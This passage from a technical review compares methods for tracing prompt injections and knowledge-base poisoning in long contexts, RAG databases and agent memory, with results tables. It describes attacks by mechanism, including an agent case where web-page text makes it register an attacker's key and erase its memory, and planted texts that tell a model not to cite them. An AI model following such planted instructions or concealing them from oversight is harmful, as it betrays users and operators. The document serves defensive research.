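GPT-3.5 is an old model, and the wrong answers it wrote may be so far from the truth that they stand out. Wang and colleagues checked this by changing a single word of the correct answer by hand, for example from "ATS-6" to "ATS-5". In ten such cases, TracLLM had a precision of 1.0, meaning that every passage it flagged was malicious. Its recall was 0.69, compared with the usual 0.77, but this was as high as it could be with five flags and about seven malicious passages per document. Ten cases are too few to be conclusive, but they give no sign that the original answers made the test too easy.

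In *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to trace poisoning without a bad output to start from. Their method, TRACE, runs before the model answers. It searches for words that strongly influence the model and recur across several retrieved texts, on the assumption that planted texts all promote the same answer. They tested it on the PoisonedRAG data, with five planted texts per query and five texts retrieved.

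One setting of TRACE detected more than 90% of the attacks on nearly all the models, and a stricter one kept false alarms below 10%. A setting in between caught 88% of attacks and raised false alarms on 13% of clean queries, averaged over three models. Chen and colleagues then picked out 17 clean queries for which at least three retrieved texts supported the correct answer, and on these the false alarm rate rose to 39%. When several genuine texts support the correct answer, they look much like a set of planted texts that agree on a false one. The standard tests avoid this problem by specifying in advance that the answer is wrong.

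Studies also have to decide which outputs to trace. The standard tests check whether the output contains the target answer as a string. Cui and Liu instead count an output as traceable if it matches an incorrect answer that one of the retrieved texts supports, so an operator doesn't need to know the correct answer. They sort the remaining outputs into refusals to answer and answers that match no planted claim.

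GPT-5-mini declined to answer 88% to 97% of the time, depending on the attack and dataset, and only 3% to 10% of its outputs were traceable by this measure. By contrast, Wang and colleagues got the target answer from the larger GPT-5 for 42% of NQ queries under PoisonedRAG. The models, prompts and numbers of retrieved texts all differ, so it isn't clear which result is more typical. When a model declines to answer most queries, its traceback score may be based on only a few outputs.

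### How many texts to flag

An investigator doesn't know how many texts an attacker planted, so $N = 5$ is a guess. It is convenient in these tests because the default knowledge corruption test plants exactly five texts.

Wang and colleagues tried a different value of $N$ in their test of fragmented instructions. On MuSiQue, AttnTrace had a precision of 0.78 and a recall of 0.87 with $N = 5$. With $N = 10$, recall rose to 0.98 and precision fell to 0.44. The five extra passages flagged per document included, on average, about half a malicious passage and four and a half innocent ones. The higher recall may justify the extra false positives if someone plans to read the flagged passages, but not if a program deletes them automatically.

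Another option is to use the model's output to decide when to stop. In one TracLLM test, Wang and colleagues planted ten instructions, more than the method can flag at once. They removed the five passages it flagged, ran the model again, and repeated this until the output changed. This took 2.11 rounds on average, with a precision of 0.93 and a recall of 0.80. The attack's success rate fell from 79% to 1%, but a fifth of the malicious passages were still in the document when the procedure stopped. A change in the output shows that the remaining text no longer controls the answer to this question, but that text may still affect answers to other questions.

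*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) presents RAGForensics, which uses a different stopping rule. It repeatedly retrieves the texts most relevant to the query and identifies the malicious ones, stopping when it finds none among the top results. The operator doesn't have to guess the number of planted texts, but the search can end too early if the method mistakes a malicious text for a harmless one.

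### An open model in place of a closed one

AttnTrace uses attention weights, which are numbers inside a model that indicate how much it draws on each earlier token when it produces the next one. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not give outsiders access to these numbers. Wang and colleagues therefore took answers that closed models had written, gave them to Llama-3.1-8B together with the original context, and used Llama's attention weights for the traceback. The first row of the table shows the results for answers that Llama itself wrote. Each test had three planted texts.

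| Model that wrote the answer | MuSiQue, precision | MuSiQue, recall | NQ, precision | NQ, recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5 | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Claude-Haiku-3.5 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.93 |

The small model, Llama, traced GPT-5's answers as well as its own, which is useful for anyone who builds on a closed model. The test is slightly indirect, because it shows which texts Llama would rely on to produce an answer, and GPT-5 may have relied on different ones. They will usually be the same when a planted text states the wrong answer openly, as it does in these tests.

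They could differ for a text that affects one model and not the other, such as many of the Neural Exec strings and search-generated jamming texts. A text tailored to a closed model might have little effect on a stand-in, and the results in the table do not cover that case.

An operator can also query the closed model directly. Wang and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o-mini, using TracLLM to run the model on different parts of the context and measure how closely the wording of each new output matched the bad one. On MuSiQue, precision was 0.66 and recall was 0.90, about the same as on open models. This approach needs no stand-in model, but it takes many queries, and the provider usually charges for each one. Cui and Liu's method also reruns the original model, with limits on the number of attempts.

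### How large a text should be

The 100-word passage is a convention, and Wang and colleagues repeated the AttnTrace test on MuSiQue with other units of text. The last column shows the result of applying the estimate of $m$ above to their scores.

| Unit | Precision | Recall | Success rate after removal | Estimated malicious units |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paragraph | 0.57 | 1.0 | 1% | 2.9 |
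| 100-word passage | 0.69 | 0.93 | 1% | 3.7 |
| Sentence | 0.91 | 0.69 | 3% | 6.6 |

Precision and recall vary widely, mostly because the number of malicious units changes. Three instructions take up between six and seven sentences but only about three paragraphs, occasionally fewer when two copies fall in the same one. With only five units flagged, recall on sentences can't go much above 0.76. The method does roughly equally well with all three units, although on sentences it falls a little further below the maximum possible score.

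The TracLLM paper reports a similar comparison. Its scores for 100-word passages, 0.84 and 0.70, imply that there were six malicious passages, which would fit five planted instructions better than the three the paper describes. Elsewhere, the paper reports 0.63 and 0.86 for what should be the same test.

Cui and Liu argue that even flagging a whole sentence can be too coarse, since the harmful part may be a short phrase in an otherwise sound text. They compare the flagged text with the malicious text character by character and measure how much of the flagged text is harmless. In every attack on NQ, at least 92% of the characters flagged by whole-passage methods were harmless, compared with at most 13% for Cui and Liu's method. Their method reports the wrong answer itself wherever it finds an exact match, so a test with such short malicious spans favors it.

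The difference matters when an attacker edits an existing document instead of adding a new one. In the PoisonedRAG tests, the attacker wrote the entire planted text, so an operator loses nothing by deleting it. But if someone changes one figure in a company's 40-page manual, the operator will want to correct that figure and keep the rest.

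## Traceback experiments on long contexts

Traceback methods differ mainly in how they score each text's contribution to the bad answer. Researchers developed several scoring methods mostly to explain which inputs drive a model's prediction, and only later applied them to long contexts. In the TracLLM paper, Wang and colleagues treated each text as one input and compared these older methods with their own.

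### Scoring texts alone, by removal and in combination

Let $\mathcal{T}$ be the set of $n$ texts in the context and $O$ the output under investigation. Let $v(\mathcal{R})$ be the probability that the model produces $O$ when its context contains only the texts in $\mathcal{R}$. With an open model, an investigator can calculate this probability directly.

**Single-text contribution** gives the model one text at a time and uses $v(\{T_i\})$ as the score of text $T_i$. Wang and colleagues show its weakness with the question "Who is taller, Alice or Charlie?" According to one text, Alice is taller than Bob, and according to another, Bob is taller than Charlie. The model combines them to answer that Alice is taller than Charlie. Neither text supports this answer alone, so both get low scores.

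**Leave-one-out** removes one text and measures how far the probability falls, $v(\mathcal{T}) - v(\mathcal{T} \setminus \{T_i\})$. It handles this example well because the answer needs both texts. But if a third text repeats that Alice is taller than Bob, removing one copy barely changes the probability, so both copies get scores near zero. Attackers often create this situation by planting several texts that promote the same answer.

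**Shapley values**, which come from game theory, avoid both problems by testing each text in combination with every possible set of the others:

$$\phi(T_i) = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\pi} \Big[ v\big(P_{\pi,i} \cup \{T_i\}\big) - v\big(P_{\pi,i}\big) \Big]$$

Here $\pi$ ranges over all $n!$ orders in which the texts could be added to the context, and $P_{\pi,i}$ is the set of texts that come before $T_i$ in order $\pi$. The bracketed term is the increase in probability from adding $T_i$ to those texts, so the Shapley value is the average of this increase over all orders.

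The table shows the scores for two relevant texts, assuming an idealised model that gives the answer either always or never.

| Method | Answer needs both texts | Either text is enough |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single-text contribution | 0 each | 1 each |
| Leave-one-out | 1 each | 0 each |
| Shapley value | ½ each | ½ each |

The drawback is the amount of computation. A MuSiQue document has about 112 passages of 100 words, which can be combined in more than $10^{33}$ ways. In practice, researchers put the passages in a few random orders, add them to the context one at a time, and average the increase each one produces. Even one order takes about 112 runs of the model.

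**LIME** takes random subsets of the texts and records the probability of the output given each subset. It then fits a linear model that predicts this probability from which texts are present, and each text's weight in that model is its score. ContextCite, by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, is a version of LIME for language models. A linear model adds up separate contributions, so it can only approximate cases like Alice and Charlie, where neither text matters without the other.

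### Gradients, citations and attention

Other methods don't need to run the model on many versions of the context. The gradient method calculates how much a tiny change in each token's vector would affect the probability of the output, then adds up the results for each text. These values are very noisy in long contexts.

An investigator can also number the texts and ask a model which ones led to the answer. This takes little compute and works with closed models, but the prompt also contains the attacker's texts, which can interfere. With GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues found 88% of the planted texts on HotpotQA this way, compared with 80% for TracLLM. When they added an instruction to each planted text telling the model not to cite it, the share fell to 55% on HotpotQA and from 78% to 37% on MS-MARCO.

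Attention weights are available from a single run of an open model. The simplest approach averages the weights between all tokens in a text and all tokens in the output, over every layer and attention head (the parallel units that calculate the weights). AT2, another method by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, uses training examples to learn which heads are most informative and counts those heads more heavily.

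### How TracLLM searches a document

TracLLM reduces the cost of Shapley values by scoring groups of texts before it scores single ones. To find the $K$ most important texts, it works as follows:

1. Split the context into halves, then quarters and so on, until there are more than $K$ groups.
2. Score each group as if it were one text.
3. Keep the $K$ groups with the highest scores and discard the rest.
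4. Split each remaining group in half and repeat the scoring, until every remaining group contains one text.

With 112 passages and $K = 5$, the search starts with eight groups of 14. It keeps five groups (70 passages) and splits them into ten groups of seven. The next round leaves 35 passages, and three more rounds reduce them to five. The search scores at most ten groups in any round.

Wang and colleagues also changed how the scores are averaged. The text about Bob and Charlie adds little when it comes first in a random order, but adds a lot when it follows the text about Alice and Bob, because it then completes the argument. An ordinary Shapley value averages both cases, so the small increases lower the average. TracLLM averages only the highest 20% of the increases. In one test on NQ with five planted texts, this raised precision and recall from 0.78 to 0.90.

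TracLLM runs the search with single-text contribution, leave-one-out and Shapley values, and gives each text the highest of its three scores. It doubles the leave-one-out scores before comparing them because they tend to be smaller.

### How AttnTrace uses attention weights

Wang and colleagues designed AttnTrace to fix two problems with average attention. One is that most of a text's attention weight falls on a few tokens, often punctuation such as full stops. They suspect that the model uses these tokens to collect information about the whole sentence, and that the weights on the other tokens are mostly noise. AttnTrace therefore averages only the $K$ largest weights in each text. For a context $\mathcal{C}$ and a text $C_t$ in it, the score is

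$$e(\mathcal{C}, C_t) = \frac{1}{\min(K, |C_t|)} \sum_{i \in R_t} a_i$$

where $a_i$ is the average attention weight between token $i$ and the output, $R_t$ is the set of the $K$ tokens with the largest weights, and $|C_t|$ is the number of tokens in the text.

The other problem is that texts promoting the same answer share the model's attention, so each one stands out less. When the researchers added more planted texts while keeping the context the same length, the highest attention weight on any planted token fell. AttnTrace therefore draws $B$ random subsets of the context, $\mathcal{C}^{(1)}, \dots, \mathcal{C}^{(B)}$, and combines the scores:

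$$\alpha_t = \frac{1}{B} \sum_{b=1}^{B} \mathbf{1}\big[C_t \in \mathcal{C}^{(b)}\big]\; e\big(\mathcal{C}^{(b)}, C_t\big)$$

By default, $K = 5$ and there are 30 subsets, each containing 40% of the texts. If a RAG context has five planted texts among 50, a subset contains two of them on average, so they compete less. The formula divides by the total number of subsets, so a text's score also depends slightly on how often the random draw includes it.

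Processing subsets of the context takes longer than one pass over all of it but needs less memory. For a context of 30,000 tokens, memory use fell from 74.8 to 39.9 gigabytes. Each subset takes about a second, and the subsets could run in parallel on several graphics processors.

### Accuracy and speed

The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, with five instructions or texts planted and five texts flagged. The table shows results for prompt injection on MuSiQue and knowledge corruption on HotpotQA. On HotpotQA, precision and recall are equal because the number of flagged texts matches the number planted.

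| Method | MuSiQue, precision | MuSiQue, recall | MuSiQue, seconds | HotpotQA, precision and recall | HotpotQA, seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 0.06 | 0.04 | 9 | 0.33 | 2 |
| Model's own citations | 0.22 | 0.17 | 2 | 0.68 | 1 |
| Single-text contribution | 0.94 | 0.77 | 4 | 0.77 | 2 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 0.13 | 192 | 0.27 | 27 |
| Shapley values | 0.68 | 0.55 | 456 | 0.75 | 146 |
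| LIME/ContextCite | 0.72 | 0.60 | 411 | 0.74 | 170 |
| Average attention | 0.77 | 0.63 | 2 | 0.75 | 1 |
| AT2 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 3 | 0.66 | 2 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 0.77 | 404 | 0.80 | 135 |
| AttnTrace | 0.99 | 0.81 | 22 | 0.95 | 8 |

AttnTrace was the most accurate method in this comparison and took at most about a seventeenth of TracLLM's time. Its recall on MuSiQue was close to the maximum possible when five texts are flagged. Leave-one-out did badly, as expected when the planted texts duplicate one another.

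On MuSiQue, single-text contribution, the simplest method, matched TracLLM's precision and recall in about a hundredth of the time. Each planted instruction could produce the wrong answer alone, so there was no need to test combinations. TracLLM outperformed single-text contribution when there were fewer planted texts. With only one, its average recall was 0.93 for prompt injection and 0.92 for knowledge corruption, compared with 0.84 and 0.78 for single-text contribution. TracLLM is also much better at finding texts that produce the wrong answer only in combination.

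Shapley values scored low mostly because Wang and colleagues used only five random orders for long documents, to keep the method's running time close to TracLLM's. With 20 orders, the method matched TracLLM's scores on MuSiQue but took 1,876 seconds, or about half an hour, per answer. TracLLM's main advantage over ordinary Shapley values is therefore speed.

AttnTrace's lead is less consistent than it looks in the table. With Qwen-2-7B, another small open model, it did no better than TracLLM on MuSiQue, although it still led on HotpotQA by 0.99 to 0.89. Qwen-2's own citations beat TracLLM on all three RAG datasets, but they found only 10% of the malicious passages on MuSiQue. In an appendix to the AttnTrace paper, RAGOrigin, the method from *Who Taught the Lie?*, matched or beat AttnTrace on all six datasets and was faster on each.

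### Results attack by attack

The next table shows how often each attack succeeded before and after Wang and colleagues removed the five texts each method flagged. They planted three texts per query and used Llama-3.1-8B.

| Attack | AttnTrace, before | AttnTrace, after | TracLLM, before | TracLLM, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base Attack | 77% | 1% | 77% | 3% |
| Context Ignoring | 83% | 1% | 83% | 3% |
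| Escape Characters | 81% | 1% | 81% | 2% |
| Fake Completion | 66% | 3% | 66% | 2% |
| Combined Attack | 86% | 1% | 86% | 4% |
| Neural Exec | 57% | 3% | 57% | 2% |
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 49% | 4% | 50% | 7% |
| PoisonedRAG, white-box | 54% | 6% | 49% | 8% |
| Jamming, insufficient information | 56% | 0% | 37% | 0% |
| Jamming, correctness | 32% | 0% | 48% | 0% |
| GCG trigger | 87% | 2% | 91% | 0% |
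| CPA trigger | 86% | 7% | 86% | 7% |
| AutoDAN trigger | 89% | 4% | 92% | 2% |
| BadChain trigger | 76% | 4% | 74% | 0% |
| AgentPoison trigger | 93% | 3% | 93% | 0% |

Removing the passages that AttnTrace or TracLLM identified stopped nearly all of the successful attacks. The differences between the two methods were small, and TracLLM did as well as AttnTrace or slightly better on the attacks against the agent's memory. On the prompt injections, AttnTrace usually found more of the malicious passages. Its recall on the Combined Attack, for example, was 0.92, compared with 0.84 for TracLLM, but removal worked about equally well with both.

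After removal, black-box PoisonedRAG's success rate was slightly below the 6% that AttnTrace measured without any attack. This may be chance, or the two clean texts removed with the three planted ones may sometimes have supported the wrong answer.

Both methods located every jamming text. The two papers report different success rates for the jamming attacks even before any text was removed, and neither explains the difference.

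Black-box PoisonedRAG worked for 49% of queries here, compared with up to 97% on NQ in the original study, so the traceback results cover only about half of the target queries. This half may be easier to trace, because planted texts that succeed despite 47 clean ones probably have an unusually strong influence on the answer.

### Results on other models

Wang and colleagues repeated the tests with answers from other models, again with three planted texts. AttnTrace used Llama-3.1-8B as a stand-in for the closed models. The researchers then removed the flagged texts and asked the original model again.

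| Model | MuSiQue, before | MuSiQue, after | NQ, no attack | NQ, before | NQ, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77% | 1% | 5% | 48% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 69% | 3% | 3% | 51% | 11% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 86% | 3% | 7% | 86% | 7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82% | 1% | 3% | 70% | 4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 63% | 0% | 4% | 47% | 5% |
| GPT-5 | 60% | 0% | 4% | 42% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63% | 1% | 8% | 72% | 8% |
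| DeepSeek-R1 | 62% | 0% | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 51% | 0% | 5% | 76% | 6% |
| Claude-Haiku-3 | 38% | 3% | 10% | 73% | 9% |
| Claude-Haiku-3.5 | 59% | 3% | 10% | 42% | 6% |

On GPT-5, removing the texts AttnTrace identified stopped every prompt injection that had succeeded and lowered PoisonedRAG's success rate to the level measured without an attack. The weakest result was for Llama-3.1-70B on NQ, where the wrong answer still appeared for 11% of queries, compared with 3% without an attack. AttnTrace found 90% of the planted texts in that test, so a few of those it missed probably still caused wrong answers.

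Attack success rates before removal vary more than the traceback results. Claude-Haiku-3 was the hardest model in the table to mislead with a planted instruction but one of the easiest to mislead with false documents. The newest model in the table, GPT-5, dates from 2025, so the results don't show how easily the same attacks would mislead current models.

### Tracing before detection

Traceback can also help detect attacks. Many detectors work on short texts but struggle with long ones, where a single malicious sentence may sit among thousands of harmless words. *LongPIBench* (2026), a benchmark covering eight attacks and eight models, confirms that long contexts change how well attacks and defences work, and that tests on short texts can miss weaknesses.

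Wang and colleagues used AttnTrace to pick the three passages that contributed most to the model's answer, then ran a detector on only those passages. They tested two detectors on MuSiQue. The first, DataSentinel, is a language model trained to recognise injected instructions. The second comes from *Attention Tracker*, in which Hung, Ko and colleagues (2025) found that certain attention heads shift their focus from the original instruction to the injected one during an attack. Their detector measures this shift, which they call the distraction effect, without any extra training.

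When given whole documents, DataSentinel classified every one as malicious, including the clean ones, so it missed no attacks but was useless as a detector. The table compares the other three arrangements.

| | DataSentinel with AttnTrace | AttentionTracker alone | AttentionTracker with AttnTrace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False alarms on clean documents | 6% | 13% | 6% |
| Missed: Base Attack | 20% | 64% | 21% |
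| Missed: Context Ignoring | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Missed: Escape Characters | 15% | 57% | 16% |
| Missed: Fake Completion | 21% | 6% | 0% |
| Missed: Combined Attack | 13% | 0% | 1% |
| Missed: Neural Exec | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Used on its own, AttentionTracker caught every attack that told the model to disregard its instructions, but missed more than half of the plainest attacks, which only tell the model to answer a particular question. This fits the distraction effect, since such a bare instruction may draw less attention away from the user's request. Checking fewer passages helped most with these plain attacks.

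The comparison slightly favors AttentionTracker on the Base Attack, because the researchers used that attack to set the detector's threshold. When AttentionTracker ran alone, they had to split the full documents into 2,000-word chunks to fit them in the available memory.

A false alarm rate of 6% is a large improvement but may still be too high in practice. If one document in a thousand contained an attack, an operator would get about 60 false alarms for every real one. AttnTrace also usually takes 10 to 20 seconds, but a program that works with a user in real time can often wait a few seconds at most.

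*CausalArmor* (2026) uses leave-one-out to detect prompt injections while an agent is running. A successful injection has to make some untrusted text more influential than the user's request, so the method activates its defence when it measures this. Repeated copies of an instruction would be an important test for this approach, because leave-one-out handled them badly in the TracLLM experiments.

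PromptLocate tries to identify the exact words of an injected instruction instead of flagging whole passages. On MuSiQue, it marked an average of 1,173 tokens per document, of which 1,093 (93%) were harmless. Wang and colleagues suspect this happened because PromptLocate relies on a detector, such as DataSentinel, that was not trained on long contexts. They used PromptLocate's published code and tested it only on long documents, which it was not designed to handle.

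### Can scores fail in long prompts?

A separate group, Zhang, Wang and colleagues, found much worse results for some of the same kinds of methods in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (2025). They hid a short message, such as an invented password, in a long irrelevant text and asked a model to repeat it. They then measured the share of the total attribution score that fell on the relevant parts of the prompt (the system instructions, the hidden message and the question). A perfect method would give these parts 100% of the score.

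None of the six existing methods exceeded 6% on either of the two models tested with 10,000-token prompts. More than 90% of the score went to irrelevant text, often common words and punctuation. On Mistral-7B, AT2 dropped from 20.4% at 1,000 tokens to 5.6% at 10,000. The researchers' own method, which searches for the smallest change in attention that makes the model produce the answer, reached 15.4%.

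This result need not contradict the AttnTrace experiments, where AT2 had a precision of 0.87 on documents of about 11,000 words, because the two studies measure different things. Relevant tokens made up only 0.72% of the 10,000-token prompt, so a share of 5.6% means that the average relevant token scored about eight times as high as the average irrelevant one. Traceback only needs the right passage to rank first, which can happen even when thousands of small errors add up to most of the total score.

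Zhang and colleagues count a high score on a full stop in irrelevant text as an error, whereas AttnTrace uses high scores on full stops because it only has to identify which passage they belong to.

Their study also includes a test that does depend on ranking, in which they deleted the lowest-scoring tokens from documents and asked the model questions about what remained. On Qwen3-14B, accuracy with AT2 fell from 82% with 10% of the tokens deleted to 56% with 90% deleted and 36% with 95% deleted. Some of this drop would occur even with perfect scores, because deleting individual words breaks up sentences. But the drop suggests that token scores can miss information the model needs, and that they are safer for picking out a few suspicious passages than for deciding what to delete automatically. They did not test TracLLM or AttnTrace.

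Another limit is that a method set to return five texts always returns five, even if the context played no part in the model's mistake. Wang and colleagues suggest checking how likely the output is with no context at all, since a high probability would point to the model's own knowledge. When they traced answers on NQ with no attack, the highest-ranked text supported the answer in 77% of cases, according to GPT-4o-mini. The highest-ranked text may therefore not be the source of an answer, and an investigator still needs to check it.

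### Traceback studies from 2026

Newer studies look for smaller pieces of text, or follow an attack through an agent's records. Cui and Liu's method, RAGCharacter, first masks the wrong answer itself. If that does not suppress that answer, it masks up to five chunks of retrieved text one at a time and runs the model again after each. It then tests up to five sentences in the most influential chunk, then up to 12 shorter phrases. Finally, it shortens the best phrase as far as it can, provided that masking the phrase still suppresses the wrong answer.

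This is a form of leave-one-out, so duplicate texts could be a problem. RAGCharacter partly deals with them by keeping earlier masks in place while it searches for more, for up to three rounds by default. Cui and Liu tested it on six models and five attacks: both versions of PoisonedRAG, the corpus poisoning attack by Zhong and colleagues, GASLITE, and AbvDecoding. GASLITE promotes the attacker's text for searches on a particular subject, while AbvDecoding produces readable passages designed to rank highly and steer the answer.

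Agents pose a different problem, because one malicious instruction can cause several actions. In *AgentTracer*, Yao, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that downloads a software release from a web page and uploads it to a code repository. An instruction on the page makes the agent register the attacker's access key, read e-mails, verify an account and clear its own memory. An auditor who notices only the cleared memory could use attribution scores to trace it to the web page. But the scores would not reveal that the agent had also registered the access key, which the attacker could still use.

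AgentTracer starts from a suspicious action and searches the agent's log in three stages:

1. It uses the agent's written reasoning to link actions where the result of one influenced the decision to take another.
2. It works out which actions, targets and conditions the user's request allows, and marks any action that falls outside them.
3. It follows the marked actions backwards. If they lead to outside content, such as a web page, it reports that content as the source. If they don't, it does not report an injection.

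The last rule is a useful difference from methods that always return a fixed number of texts. Yao and colleagues tested AgentTracer on 600 successful indirect prompt injections from two benchmarks, AgentDyn and InjecAgent. They mixed 1,800 normal requests and 9,000 harmless actions into the logs, or about 3,000 harmless actions for each action in a typical attack. In 94% of cases, AgentTracer found the exact line where the malicious text entered the log. It recovered about 90% of the malicious actions.

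The method needs a detailed log that includes the agent's reasoning, and it assumes that the attacker cannot alter this log. It covers only attacks that lead to an action. Some of its errors occurred when it misread the reasoning or when the agent departed from the user's request without being attacked.

An attack through memory is harder to trace because it may span several sessions. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (2026) separates the poisoning phase, when malicious data enters the memory or knowledge base, from the exploitation phase, when the agent retrieves it and causes harm. If an attacker edits a document directly, the agent's logs may contain only the exploitation phase. Context traceback can then identify the harmful record but not who planted it.

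*MemAudit* (2026) searches an agent's memory for the records behind a harmful action. It combines tests of each record's influence with a check for records that look out of place. Its experiments use MINJA, the attack in which an ordinary user gets an agent to store misleading records. Removing the records it identified reduced the attack's success in both settings tested. These experiments are harder than the AgentPoison tests in one respect, because the agent wrote the malicious records itself.

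Researchers have also begun to use these methods to trace outputs to text outside the prompt. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) traces malicious code suggestions to the training files that caused them, with TracLLM, AttnTrace and RAGOrigin as baselines. The attacker plants a backdoor in the training data, so the harmful text may not appear in the prompt.

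## Traceback experiments on whole knowledge databases

TracLLM and AttnTrace search only the texts that reached the model. Deleting the malicious ones may not stop the attack, because the retriever can replace them with other planted texts from the database.

Much the same group developed two methods that search the knowledge database itself. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* presents RAGForensics, and Zhang and colleagues followed it with RAGOrigin in *Who Taught the Lie?*.

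In both papers, the operator can read the whole database but cannot look inside the retriever or the language model, which rules out methods that need those models' gradients or attention weights. The search is also much larger. With five planted texts in the NQ database, fewer than two texts in every million are malicious.

The RAGForensics paper states the goal as an optimisation problem. Let $Q$ be the set of questions that users reported, $r_i$ the wrong answer to question $q_i$, and $\hat{D}$ the corrupted database. The operator wants a set $S$ of texts to delete that achieves

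$$\min_{S \subseteq \hat{D}}\ \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{i=1}^{|Q|}\mathbf{1}\big[\mathrm{LLM}\big(q_i;\ \mathrm{Retrieve}(q_i,\ \hat{D}\setminus S)\big)\ \text{matches}\ r_i\big]$$

As with removal from a single context, a useful method also has to spare the harmless texts.

### Two error rates

Both papers report error rates instead of precision and recall:

$$\text{false positive rate} = \frac{\text{harmless texts flagged}}{\text{all harmless texts}} \qquad \text{false negative rate} = \frac{\text{planted texts missed}}{\text{all planted texts}}$$

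The false negative rate is one minus recall. The false positive rate is harder to interpret because it depends on which harmless texts are counted. Over the whole NQ database, a rate of 2% would mean that more than 50,000 harmless texts were flagged for a single question.

Both methods examine only a short list of texts near the top of the ranking, and the published rates seem to cover only that list. The RAGForensics figures for NQ are consistent with 250 planted and 250 harmless texts across 50 investigations. If those counts are right, the false positive rate of 0.8% means that the method wrongly flagged two harmless texts in total.

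### RAGForensics: a verdict on each text

For each reported question, RAGForensics works as follows:

1. Retrieve the $K$ texts closest to the question.
2. Show a language model each text along with the question and the wrong answer, and ask whether the text tries to lead to that answer.
3. Remove the texts that the model flags, and retrieve the top $K$ again from what is left.
4. Repeat until $K$ texts have passed as harmless.

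With five planted texts and $K = 5$, a perfect run takes two rounds. The first flags all five planted texts, and the second finds five harmless ones.

The judging model must ignore its own knowledge and whether the text is true, because the operator already knows the answer is wrong. The researchers also worried that a model with safety training would react to a false or harmful answer instead of judging which text caused it. They ask the model for a short explanation before its verdict, which tends to make such judgements more reliable.

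They tested the method on both versions of PoisonedRAG and on an instruction planted in the database. They traced 50 wrong answers for each attack and dataset. GPT-4o-mini was both the model under attack and the judge.

| Attack | NQ, wrongly flagged | NQ, missed | HotpotQA, wrongly flagged | HotpotQA, missed | MS-MARCO, wrongly flagged | MS-MARCO, missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
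| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 0.8% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 2.8% | 2.3% | 0.8% |
| PoisonedRAG, white-box | 1.6% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 0.8% |
| Planted instruction | 0.4% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |

A simpler approach is to ask the attacked model which texts it used. This missed 17% to 33% of the PoisonedRAG texts but almost none of the planted instructions. For planted instructions, it was slightly more accurate than RAGForensics on two of the three datasets. A stronger judge did not reliably help, since GPT-4o missed 7.6% of the planted instructions on MS-MARCO while GPT-4o-mini missed none.

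The paper also shows that the system often fails to give the right answer even once the malicious texts are gone, which the TracLLM and AttnTrace tests don't address. After the researchers deleted the flagged texts, the attacker's wrong answer disappeared on NQ and MS-MARCO and remained for 6% to 12% of questions on HotpotQA. But the system answered correctly for only 40% to 56% of questions on NQ and HotpotQA, and for 80% to 84% on MS-MARCO.

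The researchers suggest that the operator repair the system by adding a short correct text for each reported question. The system stores this text under the question, so the retriever finds it easily, and a special marker makes the model prefer it to other texts. Accuracy rose to between 96% and 100%, as expected when the operator supplies the answer. The marker may be a risk, since an attacker who learned it could add it to planted texts.

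### RAGOrigin: three scores and two clusters

RAGOrigin lists candidate texts, scores each one and splits the list in two, instead of asking a model whether each text looks poisoned.

**Narrowing the search.** The method uses the system's own retriever to rank every text in the database by similarity to the question, then divides the ranking into blocks of $K$ texts. It runs the language model on one block at a time, and a second model checks whether the new answer matches the reported wrong answer. The search stops once half of the tested blocks have failed to reproduce the wrong answer. If five planted texts fill the first block, the second block normally fails to reproduce it, and the search stops after ten texts. If planted texts fill the first four blocks, the search continues through four more blocks.

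**Scoring.** Each candidate text $u$ gets three scores. The first is its embedding similarity to the question, $\mathrm{ES}(u)$, which is the retriever's own score. The other two come from a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B by default, that stands in for the system's model:

$$\mathrm{SC}(u) = \frac{1}{|q|}\sum_{j=1}^{|q|}\log P\big(q_j \mid u,\ q_{<j}\big) \qquad \mathrm{GC}(u) = \frac{1}{|r|}\sum_{j=1}^{|r|}\log P\big(r_j \mid u,\ q,\ r_{<j}\big)$$

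Here $q_j$ and $r_j$ are the tokens of the question and the wrong answer, and $|q|$ and $|r|$ are their lengths. The semantic correlation $\mathrm{SC}$ measures how easily the model could predict the question after reading the text. Texts that an attacker wrote for one question tend to score highly, while irrelevant texts that the retriever ranked too high do not. $\mathrm{GC}$ measures the text's influence on the output and is essentially the single-text contribution from the long-context experiments, applied to a short list.

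The three scores have different scales, so RAGOrigin subtracts each score's mean over the list, divides by its standard deviation and averages the results:

$$\mathrm{RS}(u) = \frac{\overline{\mathrm{ES}}(u) + \overline{\mathrm{SC}}(u) + \overline{\mathrm{GC}}(u)}{3}$$

RAGOrigin uses k-means clustering, a standard method for grouping similar values, to divide the texts into two groups by their final scores. It flags the group with the higher average score, so the operator doesn't have to guess how many texts the attacker planted.

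The search continues past the planted texts because the clustering always produces two groups and needs some harmless texts for the second. When Zhang and colleagues limited the list to the top five texts, the method missed 48% of the black-box PoisonedRAG texts and 80% of the Phantom texts. Combining the three scores mattered less. Used alone, each score missed at most 2% of the planted texts on NQ but wrongly flagged up to 15% of the harmless ones, while the combination wrongly flagged at most 3%.

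### The 15 attacks and what they have in common

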